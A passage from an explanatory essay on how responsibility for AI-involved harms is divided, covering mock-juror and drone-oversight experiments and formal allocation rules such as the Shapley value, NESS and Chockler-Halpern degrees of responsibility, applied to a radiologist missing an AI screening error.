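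Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 usable answers. They did so much more often in the novel and website cases (40% and 37% of answers) than in the two where the company had not contributed to the harm (16% and 10%). Jurors differed on how independent the AI was. One saw no separate fault in the company and gave the AI 65% because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but said it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

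Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors had started from identical figures in the novel case and ended in different places:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, after removal | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, after removal | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
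| Third juror, after removal | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third moved the AI's whole share to the victim and user, and also cut the company's share by 10 points.

The paper calls this movement "blame leakage" and measures it in two ways. The first assumes that the company should absorb the AI's whole share. On that measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The second treats proportional scaling as neutral. On that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%): to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in 3. Most of the leakage found by the first measure is therefore proportional rescaling.

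Which figure matters depends on who should answer for the AI. When one wrongdoer is bankrupt or immune, American courts often divide that share among the others in proportion to their fault. But a bankrupt wrongdoer is usually independent of the others, while the company built this system and put it on the market. The AI is more like an employee, whose whole share of fault the law adds to the employer's. On that comparison, the 73% figure is the relevant one, and the second juror's calculation still leaves the author and the editor with some of the blame for the company's product.

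The paper reports how many answers shifted blame, but not how many points they shifted on average. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some people may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI's removal.

### The liability cliff

Some American rules set thresholds of fault, so a few percentage points can decide whether a victim receives anything. Nguyen and colleagues call such a threshold a *liability cliff*. Under one rule, a victim with 49% of the fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000, but a victim with 50% recovers nothing. Under another, a company with 50% of the fault for the same loss owes at most $50,000, but at 51% it may have to pay everything the victim is entitled to, including the share of a user who has no money. Under stricter versions, 1% of the fault is enough to bar a victim from recovering anything or to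 make a defendant liable for the whole award.

When a rule bars recovery above a cutoff, how the AI's share is reassigned can decide whether the victim recovers anything. Suppose a juror assigns 45% of the blame to the victim, 20% each to the company and the user, and 15% to the AI. If the company takes over the AI's share, the victim stays at 45% and recovers $55,000 of $100,000 in damages. If the juror instead scales up the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises to 53% for the same conduct, and the victim recovers nothing under the 50% rule.

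In the last stage of the experiment, jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault again, with a calculator showing the payments. Two-thirds of them learned a rule with a cliff, a percentage of fault at which the payment changes abruptly. Few adjusted their findings so that the victim would be paid, although Nguyen and colleagues had expected some to do so. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cliff, one of them to the victim's disadvantage, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not been told about a cliff. The four rules together raised the proportion of answers on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none had a clear effect on its own. The test was weakest for the rule that denies payment to any victim who is partly at fault, because fewer than a quarter of the relevant answers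 had started near that cliff.

Of the nine jurors who crossed, four gave no explanation, and the other five explained their new figures without mentioning the rule. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, though the case did not mention this.

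Such changes are rare, which is reassuring for anyone who worries that juries bend the facts. It also means that jurors are unlikely to correct the result when the AI's share of the blame has pushed a victim past the cutoff for recovering damages. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect their full award from any careless company or user, but acknowledge that this would not help where the blame had shifted only to the victim.

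### What overseers feel

So far the people assigning blame have been outsiders. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone and asked how responsible they felt when it crashed. Each participant watched ten short flights. Half a minute into a flight, an alarm signalled an emergency, and shortly afterwards the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

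Participants with one available action felt clearly less responsible for the crash than the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and understood less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change either. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the support system's responsibility, but its results show a significant difference between the groups with one action and six. It is therefore unclear whether overseers who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible instead, or nobody.

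The group given one action also made the best decisions, and the groups given two or four did no better than the group given six. In this task, the support that made oversight safer left the overseer only the choice to accept or reject a single recommendation. Participants rejected all the options in under 2% of decisions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening responsibility as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in their final flight, no choice could have prevented the crash, so the null-party axiom would assign no responsibility to any group. People with two useless options still felt as responsible as people with six. Some of this feeling may have carried over from earlier flights, in which participants with more options had crashed more often through their own mistakes. Still, a maker could apparently keep overseers feeling responsible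 by leaving them a second option that doesn't help. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

### Why the results differ

Awad and colleagues found little support for the explanation that people blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm. In their second study, where both drivers erred, each driver received less blame when it was the backup and acted last than when it was the main driver. The human's blame averaged 70 as backup and 73 as main driver, and the machine's averaged 49 and 60. People also rated the human and the machine about equally competent. The paper leaves open why they blamed the machine less.

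Perceived control explains more, if it means having a way to intervene rather than a good chance of succeeding. Beckers and colleagues report that in earlier studies people shifted blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the person inside had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override it. Robyn had a steering wheel, and participants did not blame Robyn less when they thought Robyn was less able to use it in time. Similarly, having two options was enough to make the drone overseers feel responsible, whether or not either would have worked.

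The remaining differences come partly from beliefs about machines and partly from how the question is asked. People who think blaming software makes no sense will give it a low score on any scale. If they rate each party on a separate scale, they can still give the maker a high score. If the shares must add up to 100 and the AI cannot have one, they must assign its share to others, possibly including the victim.

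### Evidence of fairness, or a bias to correct?

Awad and colleagues see a legal problem in people's tendency to blame the machine less when the driver has also erred. If jurors do the same, they will tend to excuse car makers in these cases, and makers will have less reason to improve their designs. The paper compares this with the period before the 1960s, when courts and the public blamed drivers for crash injuries, and manufacturers improved the protection of occupants only after legislation forced them to. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, co-author Iyad Rahwan likewise says that top-down regulation might be needed to correct the public's under-reaction. Beckers and colleagues object on the driver's behalf, arguing that people's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, and that using automation reduces this ability.

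Lima and colleagues, however, warn in their 2023 paper that a law that ignores public opinion can become unfamiliar to the people it governs. They suggest making several parties jointly liable, which would fit the public's tendency to blame more than one. Ordinary judgments may also rest on good reasons that a researcher's standard leaves out. Robyn's critics thought a driver who accepts the job of supervising should answer for failing at it, and many lawyers would agree.

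A gap of 16 to 24 points between human and machine does not by itself show which of the two scores is wrong. It is harder to defend the 11-point drop in a machine's score when its partner was human, because the machine's conduct and the result were the same. That drop conflicts with Individualism, under which a party's share cannot depend on who else was involved. One could give up Individualism and say that partners share the blame, but then a human's score should also drop when a partner errs too, and the human drivers' scores hardly moved.

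The mock jurors' answers suggest that ordinary judgment is more trustworthy about who should bear more fault than about how much more. Nguyen and colleagues asked them whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so. When neither of two parties had intended the harm, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When two parties had the same features, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% by chance. This does not prove that jurors violate symmetry, because two yes-or-no questions can miss real differences between parties.

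The sizes of the blame scores matter once someone has to pay. When a machine drove and the human backup missed its error, the average scores were 57 for the machine and 73 for the human. If a court used these scores to divide a loss of 100, the overseer would pay 56, although in the earlier example even full attention would have avoided only 30 on average. Awad and colleagues did not tell participants that the backup driver would probably have failed anyway. Judging by the answers about Robyn, telling them might have made little difference.

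## How does the Shapley value divide responsibility?

The Shapley value divides a loss by what each party could have saved, rather than by how much people blame each one. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to calculate what each player could expect from a game in which players gain by cooperating. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, summarizes the idea as giving more to players who contribute more to the groups that include them. Economists later used the rule to share costs as well as gains. Computer scientists use it to measure how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) applies it to credit and blame within teams of language models.

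### Counting what each party could have saved

The *avoidable-loss function*, written $v(S)$, gives the loss that a group $S$ would have avoided had its members acted correctly while everyone else acted as they did. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the same idea for agents that make many decisions in a row. They compare the team's actual result with the best one a group could have achieved with the others' behaviour fixed. In the example of the missed error, the function has four values:

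| Who acts correctly | Loss avoided |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Overseer alone | 30 |
| AI side alone | 100 |
| Both | 100 |

To calculate the Shapley value, we correct the parties' conduct one at a time and credit each party with the further loss that its correction avoids. If the AI side goes first, it avoids 100 and the overseer avoids nothing more. If the overseer goes first, she avoids 30 and the AI side avoids the other 70. Nothing about the accident favours either order, so the Shapley value averages the two. The AI side's share is (100 + 70) / 2 = 85, and the overseer's is (0 + 30) / 2 = 15. In effect, the AI side bears the 70 that only it could have avoided, and the two parties split the 30 that either could have avoided.

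With $n$ parties, who together form the set $N$, the share of party $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is party $i$'s *marginal contribution* to the group $S$, meaning the extra loss avoided when party $i$ joins. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings of the parties in which exactly the members of $S$ come before party $i$.

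The result depends on who counts as a party. Suppose we split the AI side into the maker and the hospital, and either alone could have prevented the error, the maker by building a better tool or the hospital by testing it before use. The overseer could still have avoided 30 by herself, but her share falls to 10, while the maker and the hospital bear 45 each. If preventing the error required both of them to act correctly, her share rises to 20 and theirs are 40 each. Her share is smaller when the others had more ways to prevent the loss, because they have already prevented it in more of the orderings before she is added.

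### Why these axioms, and why they leave only one rule

Shapley derived the formula from axioms, so averaging over orders is not an arbitrary choice. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms. The first requires that if a group contains everyone whose conduct mattered, its members' shares add up to the whole avoidable loss. This implies both full allocation and the null-party axiom, because adding an irrelevant outsider to the group leaves the total unchanged, so the outsider's share must be zero. The second is symmetry. The third, linearity, requires that when a case combines two losses, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

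Full allocation is attractive when a victim needs compensation, but more doubtful for blame. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) accept it because they aim to divide a group's blame among its members. They note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably have rejected it. Cooper compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, with no definite share due to any one of them.

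Friedenberg and Halpern justify symmetry by saying that renaming the agents should not change how much blame each deserves. This is a strong requirement for an accident involving a person and a machine, because the two must receive equal shares if they could have avoided exactly the same losses. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, however, people blamed the machine less than the person when both drivers had erred. The null-party axiom assigns no share to anyone whose better conduct would not have reduced the losses, such as an overseer whose override button was disconnected.

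Linearity has less obvious moral appeal, but it helps when the facts are uncertain. The overseer's 30 is an average over cases. In 30% of them, a careful look would have revealed the error, so either party could have avoided the whole loss and each bears 50. In the other 70%, a careful look would have revealed nothing, so her share is zero. Her average share is 15, which is also the share she gets if the avoidable losses are averaged first and responsibility is then divided. A court that cannot tell which kind of case it has can therefore use the average avoidable losses.

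*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that *contribution monotonicity* can replace linearity. Under this axiom, if a party's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large too. A party with the same marginal contributions in two cases therefore has the same share in both. So worse conduct by the maker can raise the overseer's share of blame only if it changes how much loss she could have prevented. The axiom is weaker than Individualism and, unlike it, is compatible with full allocation and symmetry.

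Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies full allocation, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. The running example illustrates why. The overseer's marginal contribution is 30 when she alone acts correctly and zero when the AI side already does. In a smaller accident, with a loss of 30 that either party could have avoided entirely, both parties have these same marginal contributions, so symmetry and full allocation give each a share of 15. Because the overseer's marginal contributions are the same in both accidents, contribution monotonicity requires her share to be 15 in the original one too, and full allocation leaves 85 for the AI side. Young's general proof breaks complicated cases into simple ones, where a fixed loss can be avoided only if every member of some group acts correctly.

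Anyone who rejects 85 and 15 must therefore reject one of the three axioms or dispute the avoidable losses. One reason to question the axioms is that Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the Shapley value violates performance monotonicity. In court, though, the parties are more likely to argue about the losses.

### "She could have pressed override"

Suppose the court reasons that the overseer could have pressed an override button, and so treats her chance of catching the error as 100% instead of 30%. Either party could then have avoided the whole loss. Whoever comes first in the order is assigned 100 and the other nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 50.

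The overseer's share has more than tripled, although her conduct and the formula are the same. If correct conduct by the AI side would have avoided the whole loss, and full attention would have caught a proportion $p$ of such errors, her share of a loss of 100 is $50p$. Each ten percentage points a court adds to its estimate of $p$ moves another 5 from the AI side to her. A moral crumple zone can form this way even if everyone accepts the axioms and calculates correctly.

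The button and the log showing that nobody pressed it are good evidence that someone could have intervened, but weak evidence of how often an attentive person would have known to. The two are easy to confuse, and Boeing made a similar mistake about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond. Estimates like these should be based on evidence from people using the actual interface. The maker is usually best placed to collect that evidence, but it benefits from a high estimate.

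### Potential damage and acceptable judgments

*How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies this mathematics to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. It starts with a group's *potential damage*, the damage the group's wrongdoing would have caused if no one else had done wrong. In the running example, the AI error would have caused 70 on average if the overseer had been attentive. Her lapse would have caused nothing if the AI system had been right. Together they caused 100. A group's avoidable loss equals the total damage minus everyone else's potential damage, and the two measures give the same Shapley shares.

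Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, call a division of damages unobjectionable if every group pays at least its potential damage and no more than the additional damage resulting from its participation. Game theorists call the set of these divisions the *core*. Here the AI side must pay between 70 and 100 and the overseer between 0 and 30, and the Shapley value is the midpoint. On the true facts, an equal split is outside the core because it charges the overseer 50. But if the court wrongly assumes that she would certainly have caught the error, the potential damage of the AI error alone falls to zero. Her share under the Shapley value then rises, and the core allows any division, including one in which she pays everything.

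Assumptions about what would otherwise have happened can also reduce a party's share. Ferey and Dehez discuss *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), in which a boy lost his balance on a high bridge beam, grabbed an electric company's exposed wires as he fell and was electrocuted. The fall would probably have killed or badly injured him anyway. The court limited the company's liability to what his prospects of life and health were worth at that moment.

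Symmetry does not account for how badly each party behaved, so Dehez and Ferey allow a judge to attach weights for misconduct. In the running example, the AI side always pays the 70 it would have caused alone, and the weights determine how the remaining 30 is split. If the judge puts 90% of the weight on the AI side because the hospital overworked the radiologist, the overseer pays 3.

The English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001) follows this pattern. Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It made the bank pay all the damages for the fall and a quarter of those for the amputation,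 because the bank's negligence had led to her treatment. The bank therefore bore about £81,900 and the trust about £84,000. Equal weights for the amputation damages would have cost the bank about £110,000 in total.

Ferey and Dehez call a case a *sequential liability game* when each wrongdoer adds to the damage and the later damage would not have happened without the earlier wrongs. Suppose a driver injures a cyclist, causing damage of 40, then a paramedic's mistake adds 30 and a surgeon's mistake adds another 30. The Shapley value divides each part of the damage equally among those whose wrongs were necessary for it. The driver pays 40 + 15 + 10 = 65, the paramedic 15 + 10 = 25 and the surgeon 10.

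The surgeon's 10 doesn't depend on how much damage the others had already done, a property the paper calls upstream independence. The nucleolus, a rival rule that minimises the dissatisfaction of the worst-treated groups, lacks this property. It charges the surgeon 15 here, but would charge only 10 if the paramedic's mistake had added no damage. Ferey and Dehez prove that, in sequential games, the Shapley value is the only rule that combines upstream independence with full allocation and a limited form of symmetry. Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink, in *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law*, extend the analysis to injuries with several branching sequences of wrongs.

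Ferey and Dehez's main legal claim is that the weighted Shapley value is the counterpart of the two-step method in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, which divides damage first by causation and then by responsibility. The two do match, but in sequential cases, as they show, every division in the core corresponds to some set of weights. A court's division can therefore fit the model just by staying within the core's limits, even if the court averaged nothing. In *Webb*, any percentages for the amputation would have fitted equally well. The model does rule out some verdicts, such as one in which a jury finds the overseer 40% at fault and applies that figure to the whole loss. She would then be charged 40, which is more than her lapse added.

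The core can also be empty. If two campers carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and each fire alone would have destroyed it, each camper's potential damage is the full value of the house. They can't both pay that much without overcompensating the owner. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that neither fire was necessary for the damage, so a strict but-for test would excuse both campers. Under the Shapley value, each pays half. Neither is a null party, because each camper's care would have saved the house if the other had been careful too.

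### Cost, belief and knowledge

So far the overseer's share has depended only on what full attention would have achieved, not on how hard it was to give. Friedenberg and Halpern also account for this effort. They consider a hundred fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish. Individually, the fishermen are almost blameless because none of them could have saved the fish alone, but as a group they are clearly to blame.

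The paper therefore starts with the blameworthiness of groups. It takes the amount by which a group could have reduced the probability of the harm by coordinating, and discounts it for cost by multiplying it by $(N-c)/N$. Here $c$ is the extra cost of coordinating, and $N$ is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much cost matters. Fishermen bear a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on fines, but little if they share no language. The Shapley value then divides the whole group's blame among its members.

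This discount could greatly reduce an overseer's share. Suppose that reading forty scans carefully would have taken the radiologist time and effort worth half of $N$, while correcting the AI system would have taken no extra time or effort. Her 30 becomes 15, and her share falls from 15 to 7.5. However, $N$ is difficult to choose, and no axiom determines it.

Someone must also decide whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either the agent's own beliefs or those that society thinks the agent should have had, since a drunk driver may sincerely believe that driving is safe. An overseer who thought the tool almost never erred would have seen little point in checking it, so she is nearly blameless if judged by her own beliefs. This seems fair if the maker's marketing encouraged that belief, but not if she ignored her training. If each party is judged by a different set of beliefs,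 their shares also may not add up to the whole.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) represents more directly what each party knew, by modelling events as a game in which players take turns and cannot always tell which situation they are in. A group is *causally* responsible for a harm if it could have prevented the harm by acting differently, given the others' strategies. It is *strategically* responsible if, at some point in what actually happened, it could have guaranteed avoiding the harm given what it knew. Under both definitions, a responsible group must also contain no smaller group that passes the same test. A group scores 1 if it is responsible or contains a responsible group, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value turns these scores into individual shares.

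Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet bears all the causal responsibility, but each of the ten bears a tenth of the strategic responsibility, because only all ten together could have made sure that the prisoner lived. Knowledge can also concentrate responsibility on whoever acts last. If four bystanders arrive one after another at a crash with three victims, and only the first and third help, the fourth bears all the strategic responsibility because they knew that nobody else was coming, while the second could still hope that others would help.

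An overseer also often acts last, but she seldom has the fourth bystander's certainty. Suppose careful reading would reveal some bleeds and not others, and she can't know beforehand which kind she faces. Her causal share is a half if this bleed was visible and zero if it was not. If a correct AI score would have been enough to protect the patient, her strategic share is zero in both cases, because careful reading could not guarantee that she would catch the bleed. It would be zero even if careful reading caught 99 errors in 100. Human oversight never guarantees a catch, so a test that requires a guarantee is too lenient for it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops an approach for settings with probabilities and examines how agents should choose their strategies when they expect to be held responsible.

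### Does doing more of the work bring more blame?

Sharing a profit according to contribution is reasonable, but the same rule sounds wrong for blame. Under that rule, an AI tool that reads a thousand scans well might seem to receive more blame than a radiologist who reads fifty badly, because it does more of the work.

Contributions here are the losses that correct conduct would have avoided, not amounts of work. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value this way, measuring the risk from agents' actions against a safe baseline. An action that adds no risk in any combination with other actions receives a value of zero. Similarly, under the null-party axiom, a party that acted correctly throughout bears no responsibility, however large its role.

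This reply works only if "correct" is defined sensibly. Suppose the tool misses 10 of its 1,000 scans, the radiologist misses 5 of her 50, and each miss does the same damage. If correct conduct means never missing anything, the AI side bears twice as much responsibility as she does, although her error rate is ten times higher. If it means doing as well as the best available tool, and no tool misses fewer than 10 in 1,000, the AI side bears none. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare agents with the best achievable conduct, so they hold no one responsible for unavoidable losses.

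The running example held the AI side to a strict standard, under which only a right answer counted as correct. Suppose the standard is instead reasonable care, and the maker and the hospital took every reasonable precaution but the tool still erred. The AI side's avoidable loss is then zero. The overseer bears the 30 that she could have avoided, and the patient bears the other 70. If the court also assumes that an override would certainly have worked, she bears all 100. These assumptions resemble the certification rules that Elish criticised, under which only the pilot can have failed. If the court judges the overseer by reasonable care too, her share depends on what a competent reader with forty scans waiting would have caught. If such a reader would have caught one error in ten, her share is 10 and the patient bears 90.

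## How do counterfactual and proportional rules divide responsibility?

In the example of the missed error, the Shapley value gives the overseer a share of 15 by averaging over the orders in which the parties could have put things right. Lawyers usually start more simply, by asking whether the harm would have happened if one party had acted correctly and everyone else had done what they did. To divide a loss using the answers for different parties, someone must turn them into numbers and decide what to do if the numbers don't add up to 100.

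### Two faults that were each enough

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* adopts this but-for test as its general standard of factual causation. One harm can have many but-for causes. The AI error and the radiologist's lapse are both but-for causes if a careful reading would have revealed the bleed, but only the AI error is one if no careful reader could have seen it.

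A court often cannot tell whether the overseer would have caught the error if she had been careful. American courts then ask whether it is more likely than not that she would have. If her chance of catching it was 30%, her lapse probably made no difference, so she pays nothing. At 51%, her lapse counts as a cause, but the test does not determine how much she should pay.

The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the maker trained the tool on too few examples of small bleeds, and the hospital gave it copies of the scans so heavily compressed that small bleeds disappeared. Either fault alone would have produced the low score, so under the test neither the maker nor the hospital is responsible. The same is true of the two campers whose fires merged.

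Courts faced this problem long before AI. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, discusses *Corey v. Havener* (1902), in which two noisy motorcycles sped past a wagon, one on each side, and the horse bolted. Either motorcycle might have been enough to frighten it. Wright's solution is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition contributed to a result if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. One motorcycle, the nervous horse and the narrow gap between them form a sufficient set. The set is not sufficient without the motorcycle, so that motorcycle was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the other. In the hospital case, the poor training and the compression both count as causes under the test.

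The test also covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. If any 20 of the discharges would have been enough to do this, each mill belongs to many sets of exactly 20 that would have fallen short without it.

Overseers mostly contribute by failing to act, and Wright argues that omissions count as causes too. In his example, Bob lets a link rust, so a chain built for 200 pounds holds only 150. Carol then hangs 220 pounds on it and it breaks. The overload would have broken a sound chain, and the rusty link would have broken under a permitted load. An earlier Restatement recognised two sufficient causes only if both were "actively operating" forces. Because rust is passive, that wording excused Bob and, absurdly,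 Carol.

Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, say the but-for test still dominates philosophy, law and economics, and recommend NESS instead. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that reasoning from sets of causes can count someone as a cause even if their conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient. The mill owners example shows why courts sometimes want this result, but the objection is stronger when a product has thousands of contributors. A person who mislabelled one of a million training images might belong to some sufficient set and so count as a cause. A court could still award nothing against them, because liability requires more than causation.

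Finding that both the maker and the hospital were causes does not determine how they should share the loss. Sebok explains in *Damages* that the Restatement's section on multiple sufficient causes left that question for later. The section that now addresses it makes two wrongdoers liable for "all or part" of the damages.

### Votes and degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the counterfactual test into a number. They count how many other things would have to change before a party's conduct became a but-for cause. If the smallest such number is $k$, the party's degree of responsibility is

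$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the conduct was not a cause, its degree of responsibility is zero. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so $k$ is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so $k$ is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they do not divide a fixed total. This fits the view that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's, but an insurer can't use the numbers as they stand.

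In the hospital case with two sufficient faults, the maker and the hospital each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because removing either fault would make the other decisive. The running example treats the AI side as a single party, and that party's degree is 1. The overseer's degree is 1 if careful attention would have caught the error and 0 otherwise. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. If we take the AI error as given, the overseer's degree of blame is 0.3.

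A party's degree of responsibility can depend on how the modeller describes the facts. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. In a model that records only who threw, both throws are causes and each person's degree is 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. Halpern accepts in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that there may be no single right model.

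When an overseer's screen could not have shown the error, her degree of responsibility can depend on whether the model treats the screen as fixed. If it does, her attention would have changed nothing, and her degree is 0. If the model allows the screen to have been different, that one change makes her attention decisive, and her degree is 1/2. Lawyers for the two sides could therefore agree on every event and still disagree about her degree of responsibility.

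### Raising the chance of harm

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame by how much an action raised the probability of the harm. They compare the action taken, $a$, with an alternative, $a'$, and reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;P_a-P_{a'}\bigr)\times\frac{N-\max\bigl(0,\;c(a')-c(a)\bigr)}{N}$$

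Here $P_a$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to the harm, and $c(a)$ is the cost of $a$. The second factor is the cost discount that Friedenberg and Halpern later applied to groups, where $N$ has the same role. The action's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

The discount explains why we do not blame Bob for failing to save Tom when saving him would have killed Bob. Bob could have avoided Tom's death, and his choice made it certain, but the alternative was almost as bad as anything could be.

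Taking the highest value over all the alternatives also determines which omission an overseer is blamed for. Suppose $N$ is 100 and a full reading of the scan would have cost the radiologist 80 and caught the error 30% of the time. The value for that alternative is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If a second glance would have cost her 10 and caught the error 10% of the time, its value is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Her blame is therefore 0.09, for omitting the second glance.

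If we ignore costs and take the AI error as given, the radiologist's lapse raised the probability of harm from 70% to 100%, so her blameworthiness is 0.3. With nobody paying attention, the error raised the probability from 0 to 100%, which gives a score of 1. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use probabilities from before the action, when she did not know that the tool had erred. If the tool errs on one scan in 100, skipping a careful reading raises the probability of harm by only 0.3 percentage points, so her blameworthiness is 0.003. A more reliable tool makes each lapse less blameworthy, even though the harm is just as severe when it occurs.

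### From 130 to 100

Several of these measures give the same two figures, 100 for the AI side and 30 for the overseer. If each party is charged what it alone could have avoided, the two together owe 130 for a loss of 100. Writers who take a formal approach treat this overblaming as violating an axiom. The obvious fix is to scale both figures down in proportion, so that the AI side pays 100/130 of the loss, about 77, and the overseer pays about 23.

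Scaling gives the overseer a larger share than the Shapley value does. The Shapley value splits equally the 30 that either party could have avoided, whereas scaling assigns 23 of it to the overseer and 7 to the AI side. Her share under scaling also depends on what investigators can find out. If they establish in each case whether the error was visible, she bears 50 when it was and 0 when it was not, which averages 15. If they know only that 30% of such errors are visible, she bears 23 every time. She therefore bears less on average when investigators can establish visibility in each case, although she bears more when the error was visible.

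The overseer's share of a loss of 100 changes with the facts as follows:

| Facts | Scaled share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention would have caught 30% of errors | 23 | 15 |
| Attention would certainly have caught the error | 50 | 50 |
| 30% catch rate; either the maker or the hospital could have prevented the error alone | 13 | 10 |
| 30% catch rate; the maker and the hospital each had a fault that was enough by itself | 100 | 20 |

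In the last row, the training was poor and the images were compressed. Neither the maker nor the hospital could have avoided any of the loss alone, so their figures are zero. The overseer's figure is 30, so after scaling she bears the whole loss. A rule that sounds proportionate has made her a moral crumple zone, because it relies on the but-for test, which fails when two causes are each sufficient. Scaling Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility avoids this. The maker and the hospital have degrees of 1/2 each and the overseer has 0.3, so they pay about 38, 38 and 23 respectively.

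### Paying for a probability

Courts have dealt with uncertain causes most often in cases about toxic substances. Suppose people exposed to a chemical develop a disease at three times the usual rate. Two-thirds of the cases among them would not have occurred without the chemical, but nobody can tell which. The American Law Institute reports that courts have generally let a jury decide whether the chemical caused a plaintiff's disease when exposure more than doubles the rate, since the chemical then probably caused any given case. A company that tripled the rate may therefore have to pay every exposed person with the disease in full, while one that raised it by half may pay nothing, although it caused a third of the cases among those exposed.

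Under a proportional rule, the companies would pay two-thirds and one-third of each victim's loss. Market-share liability is similar. If several companies sold the same harmful drug and a patient can't prove whose pills she took, each pays according to its share of the market. Mark Geistfeld, a legal scholar, argues that courts should find this easier to accept because they already accept alternative liability. Under that rule, when a victim can't show which careless defendant caused the harm, each defendant must prove that it didn't.

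The method would work for a hospital that runs two screening tools and has lost the record of which one misread a scan. If one tool reads 70% of the scans and the other 30%, and their error rates are equal, the probabilities that they made the error are 70% and 30%. Their makers can therefore split the AI side's share 70 to 30. The probabilities add up to 100% because exactly one of the tools made the error.

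An AI error and an overseer's lapse can both be causes of the same harm, so their probabilities can total more than 100%. Here the error was certainly a cause and the lapse was a cause with a probability of 30%. The total is 130%, and the court must again scale the shares. A proportional rule still removes the jump at 50%. As the chance of catching the error rises from 49% to 51%, the overseer's scaled share rises from about 33% to 34%.

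### Can one cause contribute more than another?

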